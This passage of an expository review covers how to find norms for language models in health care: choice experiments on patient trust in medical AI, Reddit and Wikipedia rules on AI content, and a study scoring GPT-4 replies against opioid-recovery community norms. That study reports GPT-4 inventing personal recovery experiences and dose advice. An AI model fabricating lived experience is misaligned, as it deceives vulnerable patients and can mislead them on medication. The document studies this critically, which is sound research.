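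The experiments below asked people about their own preferences, which are not the same as norms. Researchers could get closer to a norm by asking "Which of these two rules should the hospital adopt?" instead of "Which reply would you prefer?"

### From preferences to probabilities

Most choice experiments in health rest on *random utility theory*. It assumes that each option has some utility, or value, for a person, who chooses the option with the most. For person i and option j:

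Uᵢⱼ = Vⱼ + εᵢⱼ, where Vⱼ = β₁x₁ⱼ + β₂x₂ⱼ + … + βₖxₖⱼ

V is the part researchers can explain. The xs describe the option's *attributes* (called factors in scenario experiments), and each β is the weight of one attribute. ε covers everything else, such as the person's mood or a misread line, and it can be large. In *Designing Artificial Intelligence-Powered Health Care Assistants to Reach Vulnerable Populations* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2025), 300 South African students saw the same pair of options twice, and 28% changed their choice.

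Because of ε, researchers can predict only the probability of a choice. If the εs are independent and follow a particular slightly lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option j from J options is:

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V_J)]

This is the *logit* choice probability. With two options, it depends only on the difference between their Vs. If the Vs are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one V is higher by 1, that option's chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%.

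Suppose a doctor's check adds 1.2 to the value of a reply for the hospital's patients, and every hour of waiting subtracts 0.05. A checked reply after ten hours is worth 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 more than an immediate unchecked one, and 67% of patients would choose it. At 24 hours the two are equally attractive, since 1.2 / 0.05 = 24. Dividing one β by another in this way gives the longest wait a typical patient would accept for a doctor's check. If the second attribute is a price, the result is the patient's *willingness to pay*.

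### The average marginal component effect

Researchers can also analyse choices without assuming anything about the shape of ε. The usual measure is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. It is the average change in the probability that respondents choose an option when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. In a form close to the definition in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026):

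AMCE = Σₐ [Ȳ(ℓ, a) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, a)] × p(a)

Here ℓ is the level of interest, such as "a doctor checks the draft", and ℓ₀ is the reference level, such as "nobody checks it". The letter a stands for one combination of all the other attributes, and p(a) is how often that combination occurs in the experiment. Ȳ is the share of respondents who would choose an option with those features, averaged over the options it could compete with.

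If a computer draws each attribute independently, researchers can calculate the AMCE by taking the share of options with ℓ that respondents chose and subtracting the share of options with ℓ₀ that they chose. If patients chose 58% of the checked replies they saw and 42% of the unchecked ones, the AMCE of a check would be 0.16, or 16 percentage points. The method assumes that earlier choices do not influence later ones and that the order of options on the page does not affect choices.

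### An American experiment on diagnosing a rash

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) used AMCEs to compare an AI system's performance with the presence of a clinician. They surveyed 3,000 American adults from an online panel between December 2024 and January 2025. Respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a medical facility would photograph the rash, and an AI system would give an initial diagnosis. This system reads images and is not a language model, so the results bear only indirectly on drafted messages.

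Each respondent saw six pairs of visits, making 36,000 visits across all respondents. Every visit involved AI and cost the same. For each pair, respondents chose the visit they would prefer, explained why in a sentence or less, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. The visits varied in six attributes, listed in a new random order for each pair.

| Attribute | Change | AMCE | 95% confidence interval |
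|---|---|---|---|
| AI's performance | As good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 0.191 | 0.177 to 0.205 |
| | As good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 0.248 | 0.234 to 0.262 |
| | Better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 0.325 | 0.310 to 0.339 |
| Clinician | Present during the visit, instead of absent | 0.184 | 0.173 to 0.195 |
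| Training data | Representative of the US population, instead of no information | 0.119 | 0.106 to 0.131 |
| Federal approval | Approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), instead of not | 0.111 | 0.101 to 0.121 |
| National certification | Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group, instead of not | 0.111 | 0.101 to 0.121 |
| Local certification | Certified by the local hospital, instead of not | 0.078 | 0.068 to 0.088 |

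The training data could also be "disproportionately white, male, and wealthy". Respondents neither favoured nor avoided an AI trained on such data compared with one they had no information about.

The article describes people as 18.4% more likely to choose a visit with a clinician, but an AMCE of 0.184 means 18.4 percentage points. Respondents chose one visit from every pair, so they chose half of all visits. Since about half of the visits included a clinician, they must have chosen about 59% of those and 41% of the rest. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) calls such shares *marginal means*. People were therefore about 45% more likely to choose a visit with a clinician than one without.

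Trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern as the choices. The one notable exception was that performance at a general practitioner's level raised trust more than a clinician's presence did, although the two had practically the same effect on choices. People's explanations for their first choice also fit the results, with about 26% mentioning the AI's performance and 23% the clinician.

### Relative importance depends on the levels

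To compare whole attributes, researchers often calculate *relative importance*. They take the range of each attribute, meaning the gap between its best and worst levels, and divide it by the sum of all the ranges:

Relative importance = range of the attribute / sum of the ranges of all attributes

Bracic and colleagues did not publish these percentages, but they can be calculated from the published AMCEs if the effect of biased data is treated as zero. The ranges add up to 92.8 points, so performance accounts for 32.5 / 92.8, or 35%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation without the level "worse than a general practitioner", which narrows the range for performance to 0.191–0.325.

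| Attribute | Range in percentage points | Relative importance | Relative importance without the lowest performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's performance | 32.5 | 35% | 18% |
| Clinician | 18.4 | 20% | 25% |
| Training data | 11.9 | 13% | 16% |
| FDA approval | 11.1 | 12% | 15% |
| Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 | 12% | 15% |
| Local certification | 7.8 | 8% | 11% |

Removing one level makes the clinician rank above performance, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The calculation is approximate, because respondents might have chosen a little differently if they had never seen a poor AI. It still limits the team's conclusion that performance was the most important factor to settings where patients might face an AI that is worse than a general practitioner. For a hospital that would never buy such a system, the last column is more relevant.

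The ranking also depends on how researchers divide up the attributes. The team split governance into three attributes and concluded that a clinician's presence mattered more than any one of them. The ranges of those three attributes total 30 points, so if their effects add together, governance as a whole matters more than the clinician.

### What the averages leave out

An AMCE is an average over combinations of features, so the effect in any one combination can be larger or smaller. In an invented example, a clinician's presence is worth 30 points when the AI is worse than a general practitioner, 20 when it is as good as one, 15 when it matches a specialist and 8.6 when it is better than a specialist. The average is the 18.4 points in the table, but the clinician matters over three times as much with the worst AI as with the best. A hospital choosing a particular tool needs the figure for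 that tool.

For the same reason, summing the three governance effects is risky. A third seal of approval may add little once an AI has two. Bracic and colleagues write that their design does not let them evaluate such combinations. However, they varied the three separately, so each of the eight combinations should occur in about 4,500 visits. Testing for interactions with their existing data looks feasible, and *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) explains how to estimate average interaction effects from this kind of experiment.

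AMCEs can also hide disagreement, as average ratings can. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out that an AMCE close to zero shows only that an attribute has a weak effect on average. Some respondents may have rejected the AI trained mostly on data from wealthy white men, while others may have thought it would work well for them. People may also have assumed the worst when they had no information about the data. The result therefore does not show that patients are indifferent to biased data, and they clearly preferred representative data.

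The choices cannot show whether people accept AI in diagnosis at all, because every visit used it. A person who objects to any use of AI in diagnosis still had to choose one visit from each pair, and perhaps took the one with a clinician. If all 3,000 respondents had objected, the AMCEs could have been exactly the same. The trust ratings give some indication of acceptance. For example, women and men weighed the attributes similarly, but women trusted the visits less overall, which the choices alone could not have revealed. A hospital should add a third option, such as "I would rather wait for a reply that a doctor writes without AI", and report how many patients choose it.

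Respondents also had all the information in front of them, whereas Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that patients rarely learn how well an AI performs or who certified it. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) discusses how attention to attributes limits what researchers can conclude from such experiments about choices elsewhere. A certificate that sways people when it appears in a six-line table may have no effect in a waiting room if patients don't read it.

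### Different rankings in Singapore and Denmark

People in Singapore seemed to have quite different priorities. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, surveyed 596 members of an online panel in 2023, 47% of those they invited. Respondents chose between three AI systems that a hospital might use to help diagnose and treat them. The survey covered clinical decision-support AI in general, not language models specifically.

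| Attribute | Levels | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The doctor or the AI system is responsible | 31.5% |
| Explainability | People can explain the AI's suggestions like a doctor's, less well, or not at all | 27.7% |
| Discrimination | Tested for unfair treatment of patient groups, or not | 15.9% |
| Severity | For minor illnesses only, or for severe ones too | About 11% |
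| Quality | Much better than a doctor, somewhat better, or as good | About 9% |
| Decision | Suggests a diagnosis or a treatment | About 5% |

Toh and colleagues concluded that explainability, human oversight and fairness matter more to people than an AI outperforming doctors. They contrasted this with American research in which people put accuracy first. But the worst AI in their Singapore survey was as good as a doctor, while the worst one in the American rash experiment was worse than a general practitioner. The Singapore respondents therefore never had to decide whether to accept an AI less accurate than a doctor in return for a good explanation. This difference in the accuracy levels offered could account for much of the apparent difference between the countries.

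The team adapted its survey from a Danish one, whose creators were more careful on this point. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) found that performance had a relative importance of only 6.6% among 1,027 Danes, compared with 46.8% for responsibility. The researchers attributed the low figure to their choice of levels. They had left out an AI that was worse than a physician because they assumed hospitals would not introduce one, and they wrote that including it would probably have changed the result.

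The Danish survey's estimates show how the ranking affects a single choice. On average, respondents valued having the physician responsible at 1.900 and having the AI responsible at −1.900. Their average values for performance ranged from −0.319 for an AI as good as a physician to 0.267 for one that is significantly better. A person might have to choose between an AI that only matches physicians, with a physician responsible, and a significantly better AI that is itself responsible. If the two options are otherwise identical, the first is valued more highly by 3.800 − 0.586 = 3.214. Under the logit formula, a person with these average values has a 96% chance of choosing it.

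The level "the system is responsible" probably contributed to this result. An AI cannot pay compensation or lose its licence, so respondents may have read this level as "nobody is responsible". A hospital would learn more by offering respondents realistic arrangements, such as making the doctor, the hospital or the software company liable.

Toh and colleagues also reported that Singaporeans preferred explainability to the doctor's responsibility, although responsibility had the higher relative importance. This contradiction arises because the software sets the average value of each attribute's levels to zero. With two levels, the better one gets half of the range, but with three, it can get more. In Denmark, "equally explainable" has a value of 1.106, more than half of its attribute's range of 1.942. Researchers can compare ranges across attributes, but they learn little from comparing the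 values of single levels from different attributes.

### Attributes that nobody included

A choice experiment can rank only the attributes it includes. In the same Singapore survey, 87% of respondents had some or a lot of fear that AI would lead to more data collection and mass surveillance, but none of the six attributes concerned privacy. The survey took its attributes from the Danish team, which had drawn them up from the literature and two focus groups in 2019 with five or six people each. Toh and colleagues acknowledge that these attributes may not suit Singapore and may miss concerns specific to its culture.

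The number of attributes can also affect the results. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, patients in a dermatology survey gave explainability a relative importance of 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%. When participants in a British citizens' jury had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable system for healthcare, 86% to 92% chose accuracy. The two studies differed in many other ways, so the format may not fully explain the different results. Still, a hospital that wants to know how patients would settle one conflict should probably ask about that conflict directly.

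### A review of 27 studies

The broadest evidence comes from *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies of medical AI, most of which did not concern language models. The studies contained 28 choice experiments with 163 attributes. Researchers most often asked about usability, such as how a system presents its results, but usability often mattered least to respondents. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, mattered most in 17 of the 30 applications the reviewers counted.

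That count needs some care because four of the 17 come from a single Australian study that tested four scenarios, and six of the 27 studies did not include effectiveness at all. Priorities also varied by purpose, with performance usually first for diagnosis and usability first in four of seven applications that support decisions. Zhang and colleagues warn that testing an attribute over a narrow range can make it look unimportant. In one experiment, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, but time to diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes.

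On average, the studies reported 84% of the items on a standard checklist. The gaps were mostly in places that matter for judging the results:

- Only 10 of the 27 studies stated which effects their design could identify, for example whether it could detect interactions.
- 14 described how they randomised the survey.
- 15 reported how well their statistical model performed.

The checklist covers only what researchers reported, so some of them may have done these things without saying so.

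Only one of the 28 experiments examined *scale heterogeneity*, or differences in how consistently people choose. In the logit formula, a group that answers carelessly has smaller βs than a careful group, even if both want the same things. If nurses filled in the hospital's survey during a hectic shift and managers did so at their desks, the nurses could appear to care less about every attribute.

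### What the chatbot studies asked

The review includes three studies of chatbots or similar assistants, which are closer to the hospital's case, but only the experiment by Zheng and colleagues clearly concerned a tool built on a language model. In 2024, the South African students chose between health assistants that varied in eight attributes. The odds of choosing an assistant were 1.80 times as high if it could use any official South African language instead of only English, so 64% would choose the multilingual one if two assistants were otherwise identical. Students also preferred an account with a password to one that required no information (odds ratio 1.71), and disliked permanent storage of their data (0.80). The survey was in English, so it probably understates the demand for other languages.

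The review lists "explainability" as the most important attribute in this study, but none of the eight attributes had that name. The reviewers presumably classed the type of advice as explainability, whereas Zheng and colleagues emphasised language, security and personally tailored advice.

*Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 957 patients at a hospital in Hebei, China. The women chose one of two chatbots or neither. It reported that practical information (28.1%) and accuracy (24.4%) had the highest relative importance, while cost was almost irrelevant (2.5%).

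The figure for cost is wrong because the team used a range of 0.095. The model's β for cost, −0.095, is the effect of one yuan a month, and prices in the survey ran from 0 to 20 yuan, so the range should be 20 × 0.095 = 1.9. With the correct range, cost comes first at about 34%, followed by practical information at 19% and accuracy at 17%. The team's own estimates of willingness to pay confirm that β is the effect of one yuan. The team calculated that women would pay about 9.9 yuan a month for 100% accuracy instead of 60%, which is 0.940 / 0.095. The review still lists effectiveness as the most important attribute in this study.

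In the third study, Kim and colleagues asked 500 South Koreans about a chatbot for mental health. According to the review, cost mattered most, and respondents would pay an extra $2.31 a month for a chatbot that showed emotion through facial expressions and empathetic replies.

None of these three studies included human oversight as an attribute, and only Wang's included accuracy. They can help a company design a chatbot, but they do not show whether patients would give up a doctor's check in exchange for any other benefit. Wang and colleagues let respondents choose neither chatbot, and Ploug and colleagues let theirs choose "None of these". Neither article reports how often respondents did so, which would have been the best evidence on whether they found any of the options acceptable.

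### Performance or a human check?

The American rash experiment is therefore more useful for this trade-off, despite its different technology. A clinician's presence (18.4 points) mattered about as much as improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to equally good (19.1), and more than improving it further to better than a specialist (13.4). On average, people would thus slightly prefer an AI as good as a general practitioner with a clinician present over a better-than-specialist AI without one, unless the clinician matters less when the AI is that good.

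The design may have made seeing a clinician look more attractive than it is in practice. All visits cost the same and none involved a longer wait, but real clinicians are expensive and scarce. Bracic and colleagues worry that a strong preference for clinicians could limit the use of AI where they are in short supply. Respondents also read only that a clinician was "present during the visit", not that the clinician checked the diagnosis, so some may just have wanted someone to talk to. To learn about oversight, the hospital should describe exactly what the doctor does with the draft and how much longer this makes the patient wait.

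Two Australian experiments on AI in radiation therapy, both in Zhang's review, measured the value of oversight in time or money. The 82 professionals valued keeping accuracy at its current level at 111 minutes, and having an AI that assists staff instead of acting autonomously at 32 minutes. The 533 members of the public valued an assisting AI at an extra $79, more than any other attribute in that study. Professionals may care less about formal oversight because they trust themselves to notice errors, but the experiments used different attributes and units, so the comparison is only suggestive.

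An AI that outperformed doctors was largely hypothetical for most patients when Bracic and colleagues ran their survey, but it has become less so. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The physicians were not specialists in the diseases involved, so the study does not show that the AI is "better than a specialist".

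If hospitals can choose only among systems that outperform general practitioners, those systems will differ less in performance, and people's choices will depend more on whether a clinician is present. The last column of the table on relative importance shows this situation. However, patients who know that the AI is usually right may see less point in having a doctor check it. The hospital can find out which effect is stronger by telling patients how accurate its drafts are, varying who checks them, and estimating the value of a doctor's check separately for each level of accuracy.

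## Finding norms in the rules and reactions of online communities

Surveys and choice experiments record people's answers to researchers' questions. Online communities also have records of how members respond to language models when no researcher is asking. Members write rules, vote on each other's posts, and complain when someone breaks a norm. For example, members of the debating forum r/changemyview complained when they learned that researchers had secretly posted machine-written comments there.

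Most of this research concerns Reddit, a site of many thousands of communities called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Volunteer moderators run each subreddit, write its rules and remove posts that break them. Members vote posts and comments up or down. Researchers can look for norms in four kinds of evidence, each of which is incomplete.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
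| Written rules | What a community has decided to forbid, allow or require | Norms that nobody has needed to write down, and whether members follow the rule |
| Removed posts | What moderators punish in practice | Violations that nobody noticed, and often which rule the post broke |
| Votes | What active members like and dislike | Their reasons, and the views of people who read without voting |
| Moderators' accounts | The reasons, exceptions and disputes behind a rule | How ordinary members see it, and how common the view is |

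Removed posts are especially weak evidence of norms for using language models, because when a machine-written post stays up, the moderators may have tolerated it or may not have recognised it.

### Interviews with 15 moderators

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They deliberately recruited from communities that restricted AI-generated content. At least 13 of the moderators ran a subreddit with more than a million subscribers. Their objections fell into three overlapping groups:

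- **Quality (nine moderators).** They found machine-written posts dull, off-topic or wrong. One moderator of r/AskHistorians worried that invented citations made false answers look well researched.
- **Social dynamics (ten moderators).** They said that people came to their communities to deal with other people. On r/WritingPrompts, where members practise writing fiction, someone who pastes in a chatbot's story gets no practice. Members also accused each other of using AI, which soured discussions.
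- **Governance (eight moderators).** They feared that AI would make spam, trolling and disguised advertising easier to produce and harder to spot.

Some moderators made exceptions, but r/WritingPrompts banned every use. A moderator of r/AskHistorians would accept an answer that a German historian had written and then translated with ChatGPT, because the content was still the historian's own. On r/changemyview, a moderator would allow a post that ChatGPT had polished if enough of it was still in the member's own words.

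Some moderators described disputes that can't be reconstructed from the final rule. r/CryptoCurrency at first allowed partly machine-written posts if members disclosed it. Many did not, quality fell, and the community voted for a ban. Members of r/museum protested against AI images and got a ban, then protested again when the moderators gradually relaxed it.

Moderators had no reliable way to detect machine-written text. Twelve looked for signs in the content, and six checked the poster's account and history. Six pasted posts into detection software, although one moderator found that a detector flagged every poem. Lloyd and colleagues point out that such methods may wrongly flag non-native English speakers. Most moderators trusted their own judgement and seemed unaware of this risk.

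Seven moderators said AI content had fallen after they introduced rules. But they could count only the AI content they recognised, so some members may have become better at hiding it.

### Rules in more than 300,000 communities

To find out how many communities share these concerns, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (*AI Rules?*, 2025) collected the public descriptions and rules of 307,543 English-language subreddits in November 2024. Of these, 99,969 had published rules, and 4,251 had a rule about AI. The team used a small version of GPT-4o to find the AI rules. At first the model made mistakes, such as counting a rule against bots as a rule about AI, so the team revised its instructions until its answers agreed almost perfectly with a human coder's (a score of 0.95).

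The team had also collected rules in July 2023, so it could compare 227,737 subreddits that appeared both times.

| Subreddits with a rule about AI | July 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All 227,737 subreddits | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| The largest 1% (2,278 subreddits) | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The number more than doubled in 16 months, though such rules remained rare outside large communities. The counts depend heavily on the method. For the interview study, the researchers had searched the 2023 collection for keywords and found AI rules in 4% of subreddits and 20% of the largest. Leaving out subreddits without rules may explain part of the difference in the overall figures, but it would explain little of the difference among the largest subreddits, because almost all of them have rules. The keyword search therefore probably picked up many rules that were not about AI.

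The share of subreddits with a rule about AI varied by topic as well as size. The published percentages imply that, among subreddits with any rules, about 20% of those about art and 17% of those about celebrities had a rule about AI, compared with under 2% of social support communities and 4% overall. The team's analysis of topics did not adjust for size, so size may explain part of these differences.

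Of the 4,458 individual rules about AI, 55% banned it outright, 24% banned it with exceptions and 18% required people to disclose AI use. Some rules fell into more than one category.

### What the rules confirm about the interviews

The count supports the moderators' concern about quality, which was the most common reason given in the rules. But the moderators' interviews were unrepresentative in focusing mostly on text, since only 7% of the rules mentioned text and 57% concerned images or art.

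The rules are a poor test of the concern about social dynamics. In fewer than 1% of them, moderators objected that AI content was not human. In about 12%, they objected that it was inauthentic, but many of these rules were about doctored photographs of celebrities. At least 43% included none of the 11 reasons the team looked for. A moderator who writes "No AI" may be worried about quality, human contact or spam, and readers can't tell which from the rule alone.

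The low figure for social support communities may reflect existing agreement about AI rather than a lack of norms. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that communities usually write a rule after an incident has exposed a disagreement. A close-knit support group whose members already agree may never need one. This explanation fits Bicchieri's view of social norms as informal, but it is untested because the team did not ask members of these communities.

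Researchers may also learn little from an existing rule about how members feel today. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) followed 67,545 rules in 5,225 subreddits for more than five years and analysed how members talked about the way their communities were run. Members' comments became more favourable as soon as moderators added a rule, but the improvement typically faded after about six months. Members also tended to view their community's governance more favourably when its rules emphasised permitted behaviour. By contrast, 97% of moderators' rules about AI contain a prohibition.

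### AI rules in 2026

Wikipedia's editors debate rules in public, so researchers can read the arguments as well as the result. In March 2026, editors of the English edition tightened their guideline on language models. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the old version only stopped editors from generating new articles from scratch, while the new one also covers existing articles. The editors justified the change with norms they already had, stating that text generated by language models often violates the encyclopedia's core content policies (quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*).

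Under the guideline's two exceptions, editors may use a model to copyedit their own writing if it adds no content, and to translate articles if they know the source language well enough to check the result. Quartz reports that the guideline also warns reviewers not to rely on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a language model. This warning addresses the risk of false accusations that came up in the moderator interviews.

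Quartz reports that the vote was 40 to 2. The editors who voted nearly all agreed, but they are a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's volunteers. The German edition has the same purpose but adopted a broader ban with less agreement. Almost two thirds of participants supported it, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

Norms can reverse between subreddits. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes creative communities that ban all AI images, others that allow them within limits such as one post a week, and r/aianimeart, where every submission must be AI-generated. On r/RealOrAI, members work together to decide whether images, videos and audio clips are real. The subreddit's rules require anyone who calls something AI-generated to explain why, and they forbid machine-written comments. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media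 But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) uses these explanations as data, so its researchers did not have to ask anyone for their reasons.

### Building a list of norms for opioid recovery

Because support communities rarely have written rules about AI, researchers who want to know what would be acceptable there need other evidence. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, studied five subreddits where people recovering from opioid use ask each other for help. They first listed the norms for replying to such requests, drawing on three sources:

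1. **Written rules.** The five subreddits had 42 rules between them. The team dropped those that did not concern written replies, such as age limits, and sorted the rest into six norms. One was to avoid prescriptive guidance, such as unsolicited advice about doses.
2. **Votes.** The team chose 50 posts, ten from each subreddit, whose comments had received widely differing scores. A score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. For each post, two coders compared a high-scoring comment with a low-scoring one and noted why members might have preferred the first. A third coder with expertise in substance use reviewed their lists, and the three agreed on a final version.
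3. **Earlier research.** A search produced 894 articles. After removing duplicates and irrelevant articles, and following up references, the team had 61 that described unwritten norms of online support.

Merging the results produced an inventory of 25 norms, not all of which appeared in every source. For example, sharing one's own experience of recovery came up in the votes and in the earlier research, but not in the written rules.

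The team also set aside a rule from r/Suboxone that encourages people to disclose AI use, because replies generated for a test cannot show whether a member would disclose that AI wrote them. This may have been the most relevant of the 42 rules for a study of norms about language models.

### Why votes are hard to interpret

One of the 50 posts asked whether anyone else regretted choosing long-term methadone treatment over quitting at once. A high-scoring comment described how methadone had helped its writer out of homelessness, while a low-scoring one called the treatment the "biggest mistake of my life". The coders concluded that members value hope and shared experience and reject stigma. But the writer of the low-scoring comment also shared an experience and answered the question directly. Members may simply have disagreed with the answer, in which case the votes reflect their opinion of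 methadone rather than a community norm.

Votes also reward qualities, such as humour, that few members would say a commenter ought to provide. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to name the qualities that made 16,000 highly upvoted comments popular in 80 subreddits. The model labelled 42% of the comments as humorous. When people checked a sample of the model's labels, 77% were correct.

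Scores can also depend on who wrote a post and when. Reddit uses votes to decide which posts to show prominently, so early votes can lead to more votes. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025), a study of 11 million posts, estimated that newcomers had about 6% lower odds of a high score after allowing for differences in what they wrote. Mittal and colleagues reduced the effect of timing by comparing comments posted around the same time.

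A comment's score doesn't reflect people who read without voting, including anyone who found the comment upsetting and left. It can also hide disagreement, since a score of 5 may come from five upvotes and no downvotes, or from 105 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Votes are therefore best used as Mittal and colleagues used them, to suggest possible norms that researchers then check against other evidence. Researchers could also ask members how they would want others to reply.

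### Testing GPT-4 against the norms

The team next had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 reply to 17,341 requests for help posted between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That version is far behind current models, so the results below do not describe today's systems. The team gave the model the subreddit's name and a description of it and asked for a suitable reply to the post, but did not include the community's rules.

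Reading so many replies by hand would have taken too long, so the team used an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a text meets a stated criterion. The judge was Llama-3, a model from a different company, which reduced the risk that it would favour its own style. The team gave it separate instructions for each of 21 norms. The other four, such as building trust over time, cannot be tested with a single reply.

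People then labelled 50 replies for each norm to check the judge. The table summarises the judge's accuracy as an *F1 score*, which combines precision (how many of the replies the judge puts in a category belong there) and recall (how many of the replies that belong there it finds). A perfect judge scores 1. Across the 21 norms, F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95.

| Norm | GPT-4's replies | Judge's F1 score |
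|---|---|---|
| Respect anonymity | 94.37% followed it | 0.94 |
| Avoid information overload | 85.24% followed it | 0.76 |
| Offer hope and reassurance | 60.27% followed it | 0.95 |
| Match the support to the person's needs | 39.99% did not | 0.95 |
| Avoid prescriptive guidance | 34.99% broke it | 0.74 |
| Share lived experience | 30.02% followed it | 0.71 |
| Cite sources | 5.14% followed it | 0.70 |

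The poor match with people's needs is the most reliable of the unfavourable results, because the judge was accurate on that norm. When one person asked how to recover without medication, GPT-4 suggested medications. Another wrote about being tired all the time and received a list of withdrawal symptoms.

The figure for prescriptive guidance is much less certain. The judge's recall was 0.75, apparently averaged over replies that followed the norm and replies that broke it. If the judge correctly classified 75% of each kind and 20% of replies broke the norm, it would flag 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35% of all replies, which matches the published result. But if it correctly classified only 55% of the replies that broke the norm and 95% of those that followed it, the same 35% would mean that 60% of replies broke the norm. The team found one type of error that inflates the figure, in which the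 judge counted a reply as prescriptive merely for repeating a dose the person had mentioned.

The team did not apply the judge to members' comments, so the study cannot show whether GPT-4 followed the norms less often than people do. Members may rarely cite sources either.

### When following a norm is wrong

Three experts with clinical knowledge of substance use also read the 50 replies that people had labelled for each norm, looking for possible harm. They found that GPT-4 sometimes caused problems by following a norm, which Mittal and colleagues call inappropriate conformity.

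The clearest example is the norm of sharing lived experience. To someone frustrated with Suboxone, a medication for opioid dependence, GPT-4 wrote, "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself". In another reply, it claimed that it had started on 2 mg and found this too much, and it recommended a lower dose. A reader could take this for the advice of someone who had recovered. The judge mistook some ordinary expressions of sympathy for lived experience, so fewer than 30% of replies may have contained invented experiences.

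The norm requires the writer to have actually had the experience. Nobody had needed to write this down, because members could usually take it for granted when people wrote all the replies. Strictly speaking, GPT-4 broke the norm by making something up, but its reply had the features that the judge was checking for. Hospitals could have the same problem with drafted messages. Patients may like a doctor to write "I looked at your scan this morning", but a language model should not put that sentence in a draft unless it is true.

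The experts found similar problems with other norms:

- **Validating feelings.** GPT-4 told a person who wanted to stop taking medication that the wish was completely valid, without mentioning the risks. The experts would have asked about the reasons first.
- **Using the community's language.** GPT-4 used words such as "addicts" and "clean". Members may use them jokingly about themselves, but a US government institute lists them as stigmatising. The judge's instructions gave these words as examples of following the norm, although the inventory also has a norm against stigma. No reply that used them could satisfy both.
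- **Avoiding directive advice.** GPT-4 sometimes hedged when a person appeared to need urgent medical attention.

A higher conformity score is therefore not always better. Before moderators use such a list to instruct or test a model, they should identify which norms assume a human writer and which should give way when someone is in danger. The same check is worthwhile for tests that researchers build from professional codes, which were also written for people.

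### Concerns that health forums have not written down

Studies from 2026 suggest that people in online health communities have views about AI, even though few of these communities had written rules about it in 2024. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found that people want to know when AI has generated a text there, and that this is closely related to trust. The volunteers in *PeerPen* (2026), who support others with mental health problems online, worried that AI writing help could affect trust between them, the people they support and the wider community.

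Members also use AI in ways that a ban on machine-written replies would not cover. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) describes how members of a health community may consult an AI system privately and then bring its answer to the group to discuss. Someone who writes "ChatGPT says my results are normal, does that sound right?" has disclosed the AI's role and is asking people to check its answer. Moderators writing a rule should ask members about this case separately from that of someone who posts a chatbot's answer as their own.

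## Setting norms for researchers who use language models

Researchers who study norms for language models also use the models in their own work, so they need norms too. In October 2023, Shen and colleagues invited people at a social computing conference in Minneapolis to discuss these norms. They raised three concerns. One was validity, because small changes in a model's instructions can change its output. Another was privacy, because a model's training data may include information about the people researchers study. The third was the ethics of using models to manipulate or deceive.

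In their paper, they ask whether researchers should calculate agreement between a model and a human coder, how to document what a model did, and what to tell participants whose words a model will analyse. They leave the answers, which depend on how the model is used, to the field.

| Use of the model | Main question | Whose agreement matters |
|---|---|---|
| Coding interview transcripts | Can a model interpret what people meant? | Interviewees, whose words the model processes |
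| Conducting interviews | Do people answer a machine as they would a person? | Interviewees, who can refuse if they know |
| Posting in a live community | Can the knowledge gained justify deceiving members? | Members, moderators and the community as a whole |
| Simulating respondents | Do the invented answers match real ones? | The people simulated, whom nobody has asked |

### An open letter against AI in reflexive research

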